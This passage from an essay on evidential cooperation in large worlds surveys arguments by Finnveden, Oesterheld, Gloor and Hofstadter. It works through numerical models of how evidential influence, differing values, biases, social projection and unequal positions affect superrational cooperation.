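Alice does better to check whether Carol influences her than to check whether she influences Bob, even though her influence over Bob is her only reason for paying. If she checks her influence over Bob and does influence him, he will follow the same policy and send her money only if he influences Carol, which halves her return. If she instead checks whether Carol influences her, Bob will check whether Alice influences him. Whenever her policy affects his, he will find that she does and send the money. Oesterheld had suggested that an agent benefits more from helping those with whom she is more strongly correlated. Finnveden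 finds that when influence is unequal, the benefit depends on how much influence they have over her.

Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and says he is still puzzled by it. It seems to imply that agents should never investigate whom they can influence, unless doing so tells them something else they need to know. This oddity disappears when the agents are in symmetrical positions, because a single test then shows how much each influences the other. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and a test will show with equal probability that their influence over each other is 0.5 or 0.1. If they pay without testing, each expects to lose 10 cents. If they pay only when the test shows 0.5, each expects to gain 25 cents, less the cost of the test.

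Such a test doesn't have the same effect as the postal worker's forecast, although both give an agent information about the other. Let e be the result of a test. The average influence that an agent will have after the test is

Σ P(e) × [P(other cooperates | she cooperates, e) − P(other cooperates | she defects, e)]

If her choice is no evidence about the test's result, P(e) is the same whether she cooperates or defects, and the sum equals her influence before the test. The test may raise or lower her estimate of her influence, but it doesn't lower the estimate on average. A forecast of the other's choice is different, because if the two choices correlate, her choice is evidence of what the forecast will be. In the earlier example, the forecast that was right 90% of the time reduced r from 0.6 to 0.28 whatever it predicted. Finnveden adds that Alice must not take her own decision into account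 when estimating Carol's influence over her. Given that decision, nothing Carol does can change its probability, so Carol would always appear to have no influence.

An agent who can't bind her future self has less reason to look for evidence. Her future self will have no reason to act on evidence that concerns only her present correlations, and her present self doesn't want her future self to act on evidence that concerns only her future self's correlations. Finnveden thinks that such an agent will mostly seek evidence that bears on both sets of correlations.

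Agents can cooperate even when they disagree about what a test will show. Say Alice thinks the test has only a 10% chance of showing an influence of 0.5, while Bob still thinks the chance is 50%. If they pay only when the test shows 0.5, Alice expects to gain 5 cents and Bob 25 cents, so both will take part if the test costs less than 5 cents. Finnveden observes that they could do even better by betting. If Bob instead pays when the test shows 0.1, his expected gain stays the same, while Alice's rises to about 17 cents before the cost of the test. He suspects that such a bet requires different priors, not just different evidence, because agents with a common prior are not supposed to keep disagreeing once each knows what the other believes.

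## When agents want different things

Agents who know all the same facts can still want different things. ECL depends on such differences, because agents with the same goals have nothing to trade. The more two agents' goals differ, the more each may be able to do for the other while giving up little. But if agents with different goals also tend to reason differently, a larger difference in goals means less evidential influence, r, and at some point the lost influence outweighs the extra gains from trade.

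Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* models this trade-off. Suppose people on Earth can produce either x units of benefit for their own values (x < 1) or 1 unit for the values of a randomly chosen civilization. Let v(i) be the overlap between their values and those of civilization i, so a unit of benefit to civilization i's values is worth v(i) units to them. If the average overlap is f, without ECL they should help the random civilization only if f > x.

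With ECL, they also have to count what their choice implies about others. Let c(i) be their influence over civilization i. If they favour their own values, they should expect some other civilizations to do the same, which is worth the sum of c(i) × v(i) × x to them. If they help a random civilization instead, the sum is of c(i) × f. ECL therefore multiplies the weight they should give to a random civilization's values by

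Σ c(i) / Σ (c(i) × v(i))

If every civilization they influence shares their values completely, this equals 1 and ECL changes nothing. The factor grows as more of their influence falls on civilizations that don't share their values. It can also be written as

1 + s × (1 − f) / f

where s is their average influence over civilizations with different values, divided by their average influence over civilizations with the same values.

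Finnveden guesses that f is about 0.18 and s about 1/3, which makes the factor about 2.5. He calls these numbers terrible, and expects that more thought would put the factor somewhere between 1.5 and 10. If s were 1/16, as in the earlier example of Ann and the Cys, the factor would be only 1.3. He also finds the model's assumption that other civilizations face a comparable choice a bit shaky, but the main difficulty is s, about which he feels "pretty clueless". *Comparing alignment to other AGI interventions* models the value of different kinds of work on AI. It also uses separate figures for influence over civilizations with and without our values, and both are guesses too.

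### Whether values and decision theory are independent

Oesterheld expects an agent's influence to extend to agents with different values, because a decision theory tells an agent how to pursue her goals, not which goals to have. He imagines a donation game between twenty sadists who enjoy only torturing others and who make decisions in similar ways. Their prizes are hours of torturing a slave. If the payoffs match those of the original game, with hours in place of dollars, each sadist gets 38 hours when all cooperate and 5 when all defect. Superrational sadists should therefore cooperate, although defecting would be the moral choice because it reduces the amount of torture.

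The example shows that someone can reason superrationally in pursuit of terrible goals. It doesn't show that a sadist's choice is evidence about a humanitarian's, since all twenty players want the same sort of thing. Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong have defended a broader claim, the orthogonality thesis, that almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence. That claim is also about which combinations are possible, so goals and intelligence could still be correlated. Hair and eye colour are correlated, for example, even though any hair colour can occur with any eye colour.

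Some moral realists, who hold that moral facts are as real as scientific ones, would deny that superrational agents can have different values. They think any rational agent who investigates morality will eventually discover these facts. If being rational includes using the right decision theory, perhaps everyone who uses it ends up with the same values, which would leave no agents with different values to cooperate through ECL.

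Oesterheld replies that agents don't need the correct decision theory to cooperate superrationally, because several rival theories recommend doing so. He also sees no sign that people who agree about decision theory converge on the same values. For example, Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, agree that non-causal considerations matter in decision theory, but their values differ significantly. Someone could combine the correct decision theory with the correct morality and call the result a decision theory, but a sadist would have no reason to adopt it, because it would serve her goals less well.

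This is a good reply to the idea that decision theory itself leads to moral truth, but it doesn't refute a realist who thinks long reflection leads there by another route. Even if she is right, cooperation becomes unnecessary rather than irrational. In Finnveden's model, with s at 1/3, the factor falls from 2.5 to 1.3 if the average overlap in values is one half, and to about 1.04 if it is nine tenths. Nobody would be worse off, because everyone would already be working towards much the same ends.

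If values and ways of reasoning tended to go together, the case for cooperation would weaken more, because agents would have less influence over those with different goals, without their goals being any closer. Oesterheld accepts that there may be such a tendency but thinks it very unlikely to be strong enough to make ECL much less important. DiGiovanni finds a strong tendency plausible.

In *Implications of ECL* (2023), Finnveden considers two groups of people who care about the very long-term future. Upside-focused people mainly want to bring about a great deal of good, and downside-focused people mainly want to prevent bad outcomes, especially suffering. If an upside-focused person decides to help the other side, her decision is evidence about what distant people on both sides decide. As with the clippers and staplers, whether she gains depends on how much influence she has over the other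 side compared with her own side.

Her influence over the two might be equal, because the argument for ECL is almost the same whichever values one starts from. But most of what a person knows about how people respond to such arguments comes from watching them decide, so her own decision may mainly tell her about people who are especially like her, and shared values may be part of that likeness. (Exact duplicates would be the most like her, but Finnveden expects most of her influence to come from larger classes of people who resemble her less.)

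Finnveden is quite uncertain, but averaging over the possibilities, he concludes that his decisions provide at least 10% as much evidence about people who don't share his values as about people who do, and that he should care at least 10% as much about their values as about his own. Doubt alone can't easily bring this figure far below 10%. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that values make no difference to her influence, and otherwise thinks she has no influence over people with different values, she still arrives at 10%. To get down to 1/16, she would have to be about 94% sure that she has no influence over them. Ann, in the earlier example, breaks even at 10%.

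### What a partner's values must be like

Trade requires more than influence. Oesterheld gives five conditions that an agent must meet to gain from ECL. She must care about states of the world, and her concern must extend to distant places. Others must be able to infer what she values and have some power to promote it. Everyone must also do better if they all cooperate than if none of them does.

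An agent does not meet the condition on states of the world if she cares only about her own acts or her own mental states. Nothing distant agents do could matter to her, so the usual argument for ECL gives her no reason to cooperate. Someone who cooperates because of that argument therefore gets no evidence about what she will do, so the correlation is lost as well as the benefit. Few people care only about their own acts or mental states. In a survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, only 23.6% called themselves consequentialists, who judge acts by their results alone, but 68.2% would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. Oesterheld adds that many people who refuse to lie also want others to lie less, which distant agents could help with.

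Complete indifference to distant places breaks the correlation in the same way. Finnveden assigns zero influence over civilizations with purely local values, because people consider ECL for the sake of their universe-wide values, which those civilizations lack. Most people are only partly indifferent. Oesterheld observes that most people in rich countries would save a child from drowning in a nearby pond but give fairly little to charity, and prefer local causes when they do give. Such people gain less from distant help, so they need more influence before cooperating is worthwhile.

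An agent can also be indifferent to one region and still cooperate with its inhabitants. Oesterheld imagines a man called Luca who cares mainly about conscious experience and believes that ordinary computation can't produce it, so he doesn't care what happens in universes that a computer could simulate. Their inhabitants might still reason much as he does and care about his universe, where he could easily help them. They can do nothing for him in return, but Oesterheld thinks he should help them anyway. Like Ann, Luca has to rely on others in Cy's position.

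We may be unable to help an agent even when its values are clear. Oesterheld describes the Namuhs, a brilliant alien species that thinks about superrationality more than humans do. They care only about Namuhs, who could not exist under our laws of physics, and they don't care about simulated ones. He also describes a civilization of superb mathematicians who want only to discover interesting new theorems, and who would probably find any theorem we could offer before we did.

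If we can't help the Namuhs but others can, the Namuhs still have a reason to cooperate. Our decision to help whomever we can may then be evidence that they will help whomever they can, including us. If nobody can help them and they know it, they lose that reason, so our cooperation is no evidence of theirs, however alike we are in other ways.

Agents can meet the other four conditions and still have nothing to gain from cooperating. Oesterheld describes a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples. They rule separate universes, each has a hundred tons of steel, and they use the same decision procedure. Each ton that one ruler spends on the other's goal leaves one ton less for their own. So if both spend the same amount on each other's goals, neither is better off, even though their decisions match perfectly.

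Directly opposed goals can affect both whether cooperation is worthwhile and whether agents choose alike. Suppose ten sadists, who receive hours of torture, play the donation game with ten humane people, who receive dollars, and all twenty are certain that they will choose alike. If everyone cooperates, each humane player gets $38 and the sadists get a total of 380 hours of torture. If everyone defects, she gets $5 and they get 50 hours. Cooperating therefore gets her $33 more but adds 330 hours of torture, so she should cooperate only if she would accept an extra hour of torture for every ten cents she gains. Presumably she defects. But the sadists have no such reason to defect, so they should not have been certain that she would choose as they did.

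Oesterheld thinks that interactions without any gains from cooperation are rare, because most resources suit some goals better than others and many goals are compatible. For example, the citizens of one society can be both happy and virtuous. Gains can also disappear when agents are best at promoting what they care about themselves. If the queen and king become more efficient the more they make of one product, each should make only their own favourite. Oesterheld doubts that this is a serious problem at present, because people with very different aims all seek money and political influence, which they can use for almost any goal.

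### Values that others can infer

Obscure values are harder to serve. Someone who had never met a utilitarian could still think of increasing pleasure and reducing suffering, but could hardly guess the rules of a small religious sect on another planet. Gloor's list of asymmetries included this contrast between widely known and parochial values.

In Finnveden's model, people with complex values would have more to gain from ECL if others could serve those values, because fewer agents promote them unprompted. He guesses that if his own considered values turn out to be simple, a third of evolved civilizations with universe-wide values will share them. If they turn out to be complex, he expects to value benefits to other evolved civilizations about 10% as much as benefits to his own. With s at 1/3, ECL multiplies the weight he should give to other civilizations' values by about 1.7 in the simple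 case and by 4 in the complex case. However, potential partners are less likely to know what someone's complex values are.

An agent whose values are obscure to others can still reason exactly as they do, so obscurity doesn't in itself reduce her influence. It does if she realises that no one could guess what she wants, because she then expects no help and has no reason to cooperate. A parochial agent in a vast universe has less reason for pessimism, since her neighbours know her values, and agents elsewhere with similar values have neighbours who know theirs.

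Even a good guess about another agent's values might not be enough to help it. Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile, in that a small omission could ruin a future built to satisfy them. In his example, a mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might replay a single perfect experience forever. If the values of other evolved species are equally fragile, helping them would require very detailed knowledge that nobody has.

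Oesterheld agrees that human values are fragile, but not to this extent. A universe of repetitive happiness seems to him much better than one full of suffering, though he admits that his concern with suffering may influence this judgement. He also points out that Yudkowsky was discussing how to make an AI care about human values, whereas superrational cooperators already want to help and lack only knowledge of what others value. But wanting to help doesn't make that knowledge easier to obtain.

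He also replies, more helpfully, that a cooperator only has to benefit many other cooperators, whoever they are, while someone designing an AI has to capture the values of one particular species or group. How easy it is to benefit other cooperators depends on how values are distributed. If values fill a compact region, a cooperator who gets the intended recipient's values slightly wrong still benefits someone slightly different, but if values form small clusters with wide gaps between them, the same mistake benefits nobody.

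Oesterheld suspects that some of the gaps between moral systems on Earth are historical accidents. Many people accept most of the moral teachings of the Bible or most of those of the Quran, but far fewer accept a mixture. With a slightly different history, the Bible might have required fasting during Ramadan. He thinks all such variations exist in a large enough multiverse and are probably about as common as the two religions we know. This would help people on Earth with variations on known creeds, but they still wouldn't know what a wholly alien creed requires.

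A further objection is that ECL needs values that differ from ours but that we can still infer, and there may be few of these. The values we can infer are probably similar to ours, and the rest are irrelevant to what we do. But civilizations with similar values can still have much to trade. If values are as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, civilizations with values close to ours would want a noticeably different universe. We also know of values we don't share, because other humans hold them. Finnveden notes that it is easy to benefit these values by supporting the people who hold them, listening to their advice and avoiding conflict with them, and the fact that some humans hold them is evidence that minds like ours elsewhere do too.

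We can make some guesses about aliens without assuming they are much like us. Finnveden thinks they probably prefer more space to less, and cooperative neighbours to ones prone to conflict. Biology might suggest other guesses, for example about a species that has thousands of young and looks after none of them. These guesses are too general to identify what a particular civilization wants most, but Oesterheld's condition doesn't require present-day agents to know this, as long as they can influence later agents who will. Finnveden expects future agents to know much more about which value systems exist, and so to be better placed to act on ECL.

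### AI systems with other values

Finnveden also considers cooperation with distant AI systems whose values differ greatly from what their makers intended. He discusses whether human choices are evidence about theirs in *Are our choices analogous to AIs' choices?* (2023), and gives his overall view in his essays on the implications of ECL and on distant civilizations. He thinks the case for cooperating with such AIs is weaker than the case for cooperating with evolved aliens, because the AIs' minds and the decisions they are likely to face probably differ more from ours.

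Neither of these reasons concerns what the AIs want. An AI that shared our values by chance could have an equally strange mind and face an equally unfamiliar decision. One argument is that shared values matter little because the case for ECL looks much the same from any starting point. This could also apply to AIs, and Finnveden says that similar considerations arise there. But he adds that AIs may not care about distant places or be sympathetic to ECL unless someone designs them that way.

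He is unsure whether ECL gives humans any reason to care about these AIs' values. He would be surprised if it gave him reason to weigh a random AI's values more than half as much as his own. He also doubts that including AIs would more than double the value of helping distant civilizations in general, since he doesn't expect AIs to control many more civilizations than evolved species do. He allows that, on reflection, he might find cooperating with these AIs as reasonable as cooperating with evolved aliens.

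## When agents have different biases

Agents who are able and willing to help each other may still reason badly about how to do it, but this doesn't necessarily weaken the link between their decisions. If everyone who considers superrational cooperation overestimates how much they would have to give up, they will all turn down the same worthwhile deals. A bias is more likely to weaken the link when it depends on an agent's position, as when each agent is biased towards whatever rule favours her own values.

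In the earlier example, two agents follow the same reasoning unless a passing mood overrides it. Here a bias can override it instead, and each agent still gives in independently of the other. The table shows their evidential influence, r, for three kinds of bias, each as likely to favour C as D.

| Chance of following the reasoning | Bias pushes both the same way | Unrelated moods | Bias pushes them in opposite ways |
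|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.09 | −0.40 |

If both agents nearly always follow the reasoning, it hardly matters whether their biases are shared or opposed. If they follow it half the time, r is 0.5 with a shared bias and zero with opposed biases. A shared bias can even link the choices of agents who seldom reason, though they may then agree on a bad rule.

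### Superrationalizing

An agent may not notice that a bias led her to choose her cooperation heuristic. In his post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Gloor calls this "superrationalizing", a word he first heard from Carl Shulman. An agent superrationalizes when the heuristic she thinks she follows differs from the one that guides her choice. She expects others to follow the heuristic she has in mind, but her choice is evidence only about whether they follow the one she actually uses.

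Gloor illustrates the mistake with two invented value systems. Straightforwardists have priorities that most value systems interested in ECL share. Complicatedists get little out of these popular projects. Each group might argue as follows:

| Step | Straightforwardists | Complicatedists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If everyone just does what benefits many value systems, ours will do well. | If everyone just does what benefits many value systems, ours will get nothing. |
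| 2 | So we can afford to think crudely about whom to help. | So we should take extra care that no value system loses out. |
| 3 | If we think crudely, others will too. | If we take extra care, others will too. |
| 4 | So our values will do well. | So somebody will look after our values. |

Both arguments fail at step 3. The Straightforwardists think crudely because it suits them, a reason the Complicatedists don't share. The Complicatedists take extra care because their own values are at risk, and the Straightforwardists' values are not. In Gloor's example, the Complicatedists put much of their effort into helping Supercomplicatedism, which has few adherents and priorities that are very hard to work out. Their decision may be some evidence that other threatened minorities are doing the same, but it is little evidence about the majority, whose neglect worried them.

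According to Gloor, both groups need a procedure that benefits each value system equally, relative to how common and powerful its adherents are. The Straightforwardists then have a reason to help the Complicatedists, and the Complicatedists have a reason not to be too cautious. If everyone does this properly, nobody can gain an unfair advantage from an asymmetry, though he admits that doing so may be extremely complicated.

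Complicatedists can also go wrong by trusting the majority too much. Suppose most cooperators benefit from a project Z, which is neutral or slightly bad by Complicatedist standards. A Complicatedist reasons that supporting Z is the diligent choice for the common good. She thinks that if she is diligent, others will be too, so whoever is best placed to help Complicatedism will notice and do so.

Gloor considers this reasoning sound in theory but risky. If she chose Z because it was the easiest thing to think of, and never checked whether she was well placed to help some rare value system, then supporting Z wasn't diligent and the reasoning fails. Her decision is then evidence that others will also settle for Z because it is the easiest thing to think of. If even the Complicatedists end up working on Z, she can hardly expect people who benefit from Z to work on anything else.

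Suppose she gives up 1 unit of value by working on Z, diligent help from others would be worth 5 units to her, and her influence over them is 0.5. She expects a return of 2.5 units. But if there is only a 30% chance that her own search was as careful as the one she needs from them, the expected return is 0.75 units, which is less than she gives up, so she should not work on Z.

Random choices create a similar risk. An agent can't study every rare value system, so Gloor suggests that she sometimes let chance decide which one to explore. But suppose she resolves to do something that sets back her own goals if a die comes up six five times in a row. If she wouldn't actually do it, she has no reason to think that others would. The chance of five sixes is 1 in 7,776, so she will probably never find out that she wouldn't have followed through. Hofstadter likewise argued that players who roll a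 die to decide whether to reply to Platonia haven't committed to following the die if they would ignore an unlucky roll.

### Status, past investment, risk and salience

Several of the asymmetries on Gloor's list could lead agents to superrationalize, including the pull of high-status causes. Projects that the majority favours tend to be prestigious and may attract Complicatedists who are agreeable and dislike seeing people work on such different things. Other value systems attract contrarians, who may avoid popular projects for equally poor reasons. The rule "join what your community admires" requires a great sacrifice from a Complicatedist and almost none from a Straightforwardist, though it sounds like a rule everyone could share. If a Complicatedist joins because she enjoys the approval, she has no evidence that a Straightforwardist will ever make a comparable sacrifice for her.

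Agents also differ in how much work they have already put into their current priorities. Suppose two agents would each lose 1 by cooperating and gain 2 if the other cooperated, and both put r at 0.6. The benefit exceeds the threshold of 5/3, so both should cooperate. But if one of them counts her past work as a further loss of 0.5, she will need a benefit of at least 2.5, so she will refuse. The other agent can't treat his own willingness to cooperate as evidence that someone with that bias will do the same. (Past work may also have given her skills that would be useless elsewhere, which is a good reason to keep her current priorities.) An agent who dislikes risk also has a higher threshold, because the gains from ECL are speculative.

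Some agents may also be more likely than others to think of cooperating. Gloor suggests that people whose priorities partly conflict with everyone else's think about cooperation often, so they may discover ECL early and change their behaviour more in response. Suppose the idea occurs to 60% of a minority but only 10% of the majority, and that all who think of it decide alike. A minority member who has thought of it has an influence of only 0.1 over a random majority member, because the other 90% will not cooperate whatever she decides. A majority member who has thought of it has an influence of 0.6 over a random minority member. For a single pair, the product of the influences is 0.06, so the product of the two agents' benefit-to-cost ratios must exceed about 17. If the idea occurred to 60% of both groups, the product of the ratios would need to exceed only about 2.8.

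### Whether honest mistakes balance out

Gloor's practical procedure for choosing whom to help relies on intuition at many steps. In an earlier draft for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he argued that this need not favour any value system, because if people genuinely look for the impartially best heuristic, their biases should be equally likely to give any value system too much weight or too little. The published version repeats the claim more cautiously and adds that the procedure might not produce any gains, given all the ways it could go wrong.

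Good intentions can stop people from deliberately favouring themselves, but they don't remove the other causes of error. People understand their own values best, and simple values are easier to work with than complicated ones. Gloor himself warns in the same post that when people take shortcuts, they may predictably benefit some value systems and neglect others. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors are equally likely to favour anyone, unless honest people take no shortcuts.

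Even when all agents make errors of the same size, minorities can suffer most of the harm. Suppose there are 90 Straightforwardists and 10 Complicatedists, and a fair rule would have everyone give 90% of their effort to Straightforwardist values and 10% to Complicatedist values. If each agent gives her own side ten percentage points too much, the Straightforwardists give Complicatedist values nothing and the Complicatedists give them 20%. Complicatedist values then receive the effort of 2 people instead of 10, while Straightforwardist values receive the effort of 98 instead of 90.

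The claim works better for independent errors. If each agent is equally likely to give the Complicatedists ten points too much or too little, most of the errors cancel out in a large population. But if everyone makes the same mistake, the Complicatedists receive the effort of either 20 people or none, instead of always receiving the effort of 10. If benefits grow with the square root of effort, this lowers the Complicatedists' average benefit by 29%, but the Straightforwardists' by only 0.2%. So a shared bias, which keeps decisions correlated, can be particularly bad for a value system with few adherents.

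Some of Gloor's suggestions would reduce the problem. He advises asking a value system's adherents what would help it, and giving extra weight to value systems that have lost out along the way. In the ideal version of his procedure, an agent would also predict how partly irrational cooperators will behave and adjust the weights until every value system gains about equally, though he tells humans not to attempt this. These steps require people to identify the errors they are correcting, as well as sincerely try to be impartial.

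### What Hofstadter's friends did

How much these biases matter depends on how similarly people reason to begin with. Hofstadter's game with his friends provides a little evidence about this. Six players cooperated and earned $15 each. The other fourteen defected and earned $43 each, less than the $57 each would have earned if all had cooperated.

Several of the defectors gave much the same reason. David Policansky compared the choice to one between two buttons, where the D button always paid more. Dorothy Denning said she would do at least as well by defecting. Sidney Nagel lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, since his choice would not affect anyone else's. Robert Axelrod, who had shown how well cooperative strategies do in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Martin Gardner got lost trying to work out what each player would expect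 the others to expect, and defected with regret.

The cooperators gave very different reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the victim of a swindle than the swindler. Charles Brenner was protecting his reputation, and Chris Morgan had tossed a coin. Oesterheld concludes from such replies that the players did not reason superrationally, although some made the superrational choice for other reasons.

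A superrational player would probably have been right to defect against Hofstadter's friends. Suppose six of her nineteen opponents cooperate whatever she does, m of them match her choice, and the rest defect. If she cooperates, she gets $3 from each cooperator, or 3 × (m + 6) dollars in total. If she defects, she gets $43, so cooperating pays more only if at least nine opponents match her. Probably fewer would have, since Hofstadter thought nearly all his friends had missed the crucial step in the argument.

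The twenty players were quite predictable as a group. Five of the first seven replies were defections, which suggested a final result of about 14 to 6, and that was the result. Hofstadter explains this by comparing the players to voters, who all feel much the same pressures but give them different weights. Individuals were harder to predict. He had expected Dorothy Denning to cooperate and her husband Peter to defect, but they did the reverse. Two players chosen at random would have made the same choice only 56% of the time. One round can't show whether the players' decisions were correlated, though, because an influence on all the players would have changed the overall proportion of cooperators, and one round provides only one such proportion.

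Hofstadter's next experiment suggested that people underestimate how typical they are. He invited readers of *Scientific American* to enter a lottery for a prize of $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. Each reader could claim any number of entries on a single postcard. He estimated that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully. If each of them had rolled a die with 6,667 sides and sent one entry only if a particular number came up, the expected prize would have been nearly $520,000.

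More than 2,000 people replied instead. Of these, 1,133 asked for one entry, and many of them congratulated themselves on cooperating. Fourteen asked for a googolplex of entries (a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros), and others filled their postcards with definitions of even larger numbers, so the prize was effectively zero. Hofstadter suspects that nearly everyone who asked for more than a million entries thought nobody else would.

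Merely suspecting that others are different can also prevent cooperation. The mathematician Bob Wolf invented a game in which twenty people each decide whether to push a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who refrained get nothing. Hofstadter thought it obvious that nobody should push, while Wolf said he would push even if the other players were all logicians. A player who treats the others' choices as independent should refrain only if she thinks each of them is at least 89% likely to refrain. If she has small doubts about them, she may realise that they have similar doubts about her, which gives everyone more reason to push. This "reverberant doubt", as Hofstadter calls it, could lead twenty people who reason in the same way to push because each fears that somebody is different.

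### Expecting others to be like oneself

Social projection is psychologists' term for the habit of expecting others to resemble oneself. Krueger and Acevedo (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, proposed that social projection can explain why people cooperate in one-shot dilemmas. Toma and Woltin (2012), in *Motivational and Contextual Considerations Concerning the Social Projection Hypothesis*, describe such cooperation as a robust finding that is puzzling on the standard account of rationality. If people expect others to respond as they do, they will expect more cooperation from others when they cooperate than when they defect. Their reasoning would then be much like what evidential decision theory recommends.

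Krueger, DiDonato and Freestone (2012), in *Social Projection Can Solve Social Dilemmas*, used a modified prisoner's dilemma to test social projection against rival explanations. They report that three studies, which they call illustrative, supported projection and none of the other explanations. According to *Social Projection as a Source of Cooperation*, a later summary, the theory also correctly predicts that how often people cooperate changes with the payoffs.

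The effect of payoffs on cooperation is weak evidence for projection, because payoffs would have the same effect if players were altruistic. In a game where cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, someone who relies on similarity cooperates when r × b is greater than c. Someone who values the other player's gains at a fraction w of her own cooperates when w × b is greater than c. These rules are identical if w equals r, so distinguishing them requires a test such as the modified game.

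Oesterheld lists other explanations for one-shot cooperation. Yudkowsky thinks that people can't pretend to be selfish, even when the instructions tell them to. In an experiment by Kanazawa and Fontaine, cooperation rates depended on subtle cues that participants' reputation was at stake, such as a video image of another participant. Gary Drescher, by contrast, argues that people do take correlations into account without having a theory about them. He thinks that because they lack a theory, they may be open to clever arguments for defecting. Leslie finds traces of the same reasoning in voters who ask themselves what would happen if everyone in their party stayed in bed.

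In their meta-analysis *Social Projection to Ingroups and Outgroups* (2005), Robbins and Krueger found that people project more onto groups they belong to than onto other groups. *They cooperate with us* (2008) reports that, across 48 studies, the correlation between how people described themselves and how they described a group averaged 0.46 for their own group and 0.13 for other groups.

The ratio of these correlations is about 0.28, close to Finnveden's guess that his influence over civilizations with different values is a third of his influence over those that share his. But the studies measured how similar people thought a group was to themselves, not how similar it was, and they covered things such as attitudes and traits rather than decisions whether to cooperate. Robbins and Krueger found that people projected more onto groups formed in a laboratory than onto real social categories.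 Members of a laboratory group presumably have less in common, so projection does not seem to reliably indicate actual similarity.

Misjudging similarity can leave an agent worse off. Suppose she thinks r is 0.6 when it is really 0.2, and the other's cooperation would give her twice what she gives up by cooperating. She expects cooperating to improve her prospects by 0.2 times what she gives up, but it actually worsens them by 0.6 times that amount. But if everyone makes the same mistake, they all cooperate, and each ends up better off than if they had all estimated r correctly and defected.

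*Evolving useful delusions* (2014) simulated agents playing a prisoner's dilemma on a random network in which each had three neighbours. Some evolved mistaken views of the payoffs, and some evolved "quasi-magical thinking", a tendency to reason as though one's own choice could affect what others choose. These mistakes helped the agents cooperate and left them better off overall, although an outside observer would have called their choices irrational. Mistaken views of the payoffs promoted cooperation more than quasi-magical thinking did. Widespread cooperation is therefore poor evidence that people's decisions are correlated, or even that people believe they are.

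Projection can also be justified when the players' choices look unrelated. Krueger, DiDonato and Freestone point out that the correlation across pairs of players is zero, because the players act independently, but each player can still expect her own choice to correlate with the other's. Suppose a player thinks it equally likely that 30% or 70% of people cooperate, and regards herself as typical. If she cooperates, the 70% figure becomes more likely, and she should put the chance that the other player cooperates at 0.58. If she defects, she should put it at 0.42. Her influence is the difference, 0.16, although an observer who knew the true proportion would find no correlation.

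This is just enough for the donation game, which requires r to be above 0.13. Even if she thought every proportion from 0% to 100% equally likely, r would be only 1/3, which is below the 0.43 needed in Hofstadter's game when the chance of a match is the same for either choice. As she learned how people usually play, r would shrink further. She can also use these figures only while she regards herself as typical, which is hard if an unusual argument about correlated decisions persuaded her to cooperate.

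## When agents have unequal resources and power

A player can treat her own choice as evidence about other people only if she thinks she is typical, which is hard if she is far richer or stronger than they are. A more basic question is what a strong agent would gain by helping a weak one who can never do anything for her in return.

### Help that nobody repays

Oesterheld, citing Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006), argues that superrational cooperation doesn't require reciprocity. Ann can gain by helping Bo, who can't help her, if her decision is evidence that a third party such as Cy will help her.

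Oesterheld's donation circle has six players. A player who cooperates gives the next player $5, and a player who defects gives herself $2. Only a player's predecessor can help her, and she cannot help her predecessor in return. If she cooperates, she gives up $2 and expects to receive $5 × r more, where r is her evidential influence over her predecessor. So she should cooperate if r is above 0.4.

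If the six played many rounds and saw what their predecessors had done, they could also cooperate for causal reasons. Each could treat the next player as her predecessor had treated her, so that her cooperation eventually came back to her if all five others passed it on. If each does so 90% of the time, the probability of this is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. In a circle of twenty, it is only 0.14. The superrational reason to cooperate doesn't weaken as the circle grows, because it depends only on a player's influence over one other person.

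The donation ladder removes the causal reason altogether. The players now stand in a line, so nobody can help the first player and the last player can help nobody. They don't know their positions. If p is the chance that a player is first, she should cooperate when

5 × (1 − p) × r > 2

With r at 1, p must be below 0.6, and with r at 0.8, p must be below 0.5. In a line of a hundred players, p is 0.01, so the threshold for r is 0.404, hardly higher than in the circle. Exact copies do better by cooperating even in a line of two, where each expects $2.50 from cooperating and $2 from defecting. If everyone instead followed the rule "help only those who can help you back", nobody on the ladder would help anyone.

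Oesterheld also describes a branching version in which a cooperator gives at least three later players $2 each and a defector keeps $5. If cooperators help exactly three players and the list is long, each player receives about $6 on average when everyone cooperates. A player who doesn't know her position then expects more money from cooperating than from defecting only if r is above about 0.83.

A person's successive selves may also form a ladder, since she can help her future selves but they can't repay her. Oesterheld, again citing Drescher, suggests that someone who cares mainly about her present experiences could still treat her future selves well, because doing so is evidence that her past selves treated her well. This example is less convincing than the others, since she can usually remember what her past selves did. Once she has consulted those memories, as with the postal worker's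 forecast, her choice provides little further evidence.

### Knowing one's place in the line

Suppose the players on the ladder learn their positions. No. 1 has nobody above her to influence, so she defects. No. 2 can work out that she will defect whatever he does, and only she could help him, so he defects too. No. 3 expects this and defects, and so does every player below.

In a line of a hundred, the players average $4.95 each if they all cooperate, compared with $5 in a circle. The inequality between their positions costs them an average of five cents each. Learning their positions costs them another $2.95, because they then all defect and get $2 each. Before learning their positions, they would all have committed to cooperating, and updateless players would still cooperate afterward.

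Players can still cooperate when they know their positions only roughly. Suppose r is 0.7 and the players learn only which block of three they are in. A player in the first block has a one in three chance of being No. 1, so cooperating brings her an expected 5 × 2/3 × 0.7, or about $2.33. This is more than $2, so she cooperates. Players in later blocks have at least as much reason to cooperate. But if the blocks contain only two players, cooperating brings a player in the first block an expected $1.75, so she defects. Players in the second block then can't expect any help from the first, so they defect too, and the same reasoning applies to each later block.

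Oesterheld thinks players far down the line might avoid the unravelling by not thinking about it. No. 42 defects only because of what she believes about the 41 players ahead of her. If she assumes that No. 41 will choose as she does, because their positions are so similar, other players with similar numbers will probably reason the same way. This advice is hard to follow because someone who has understood the argument can't decide to forget it. No. 42 also needs a better than 40% chance that No. 41 has ignored the argument too.

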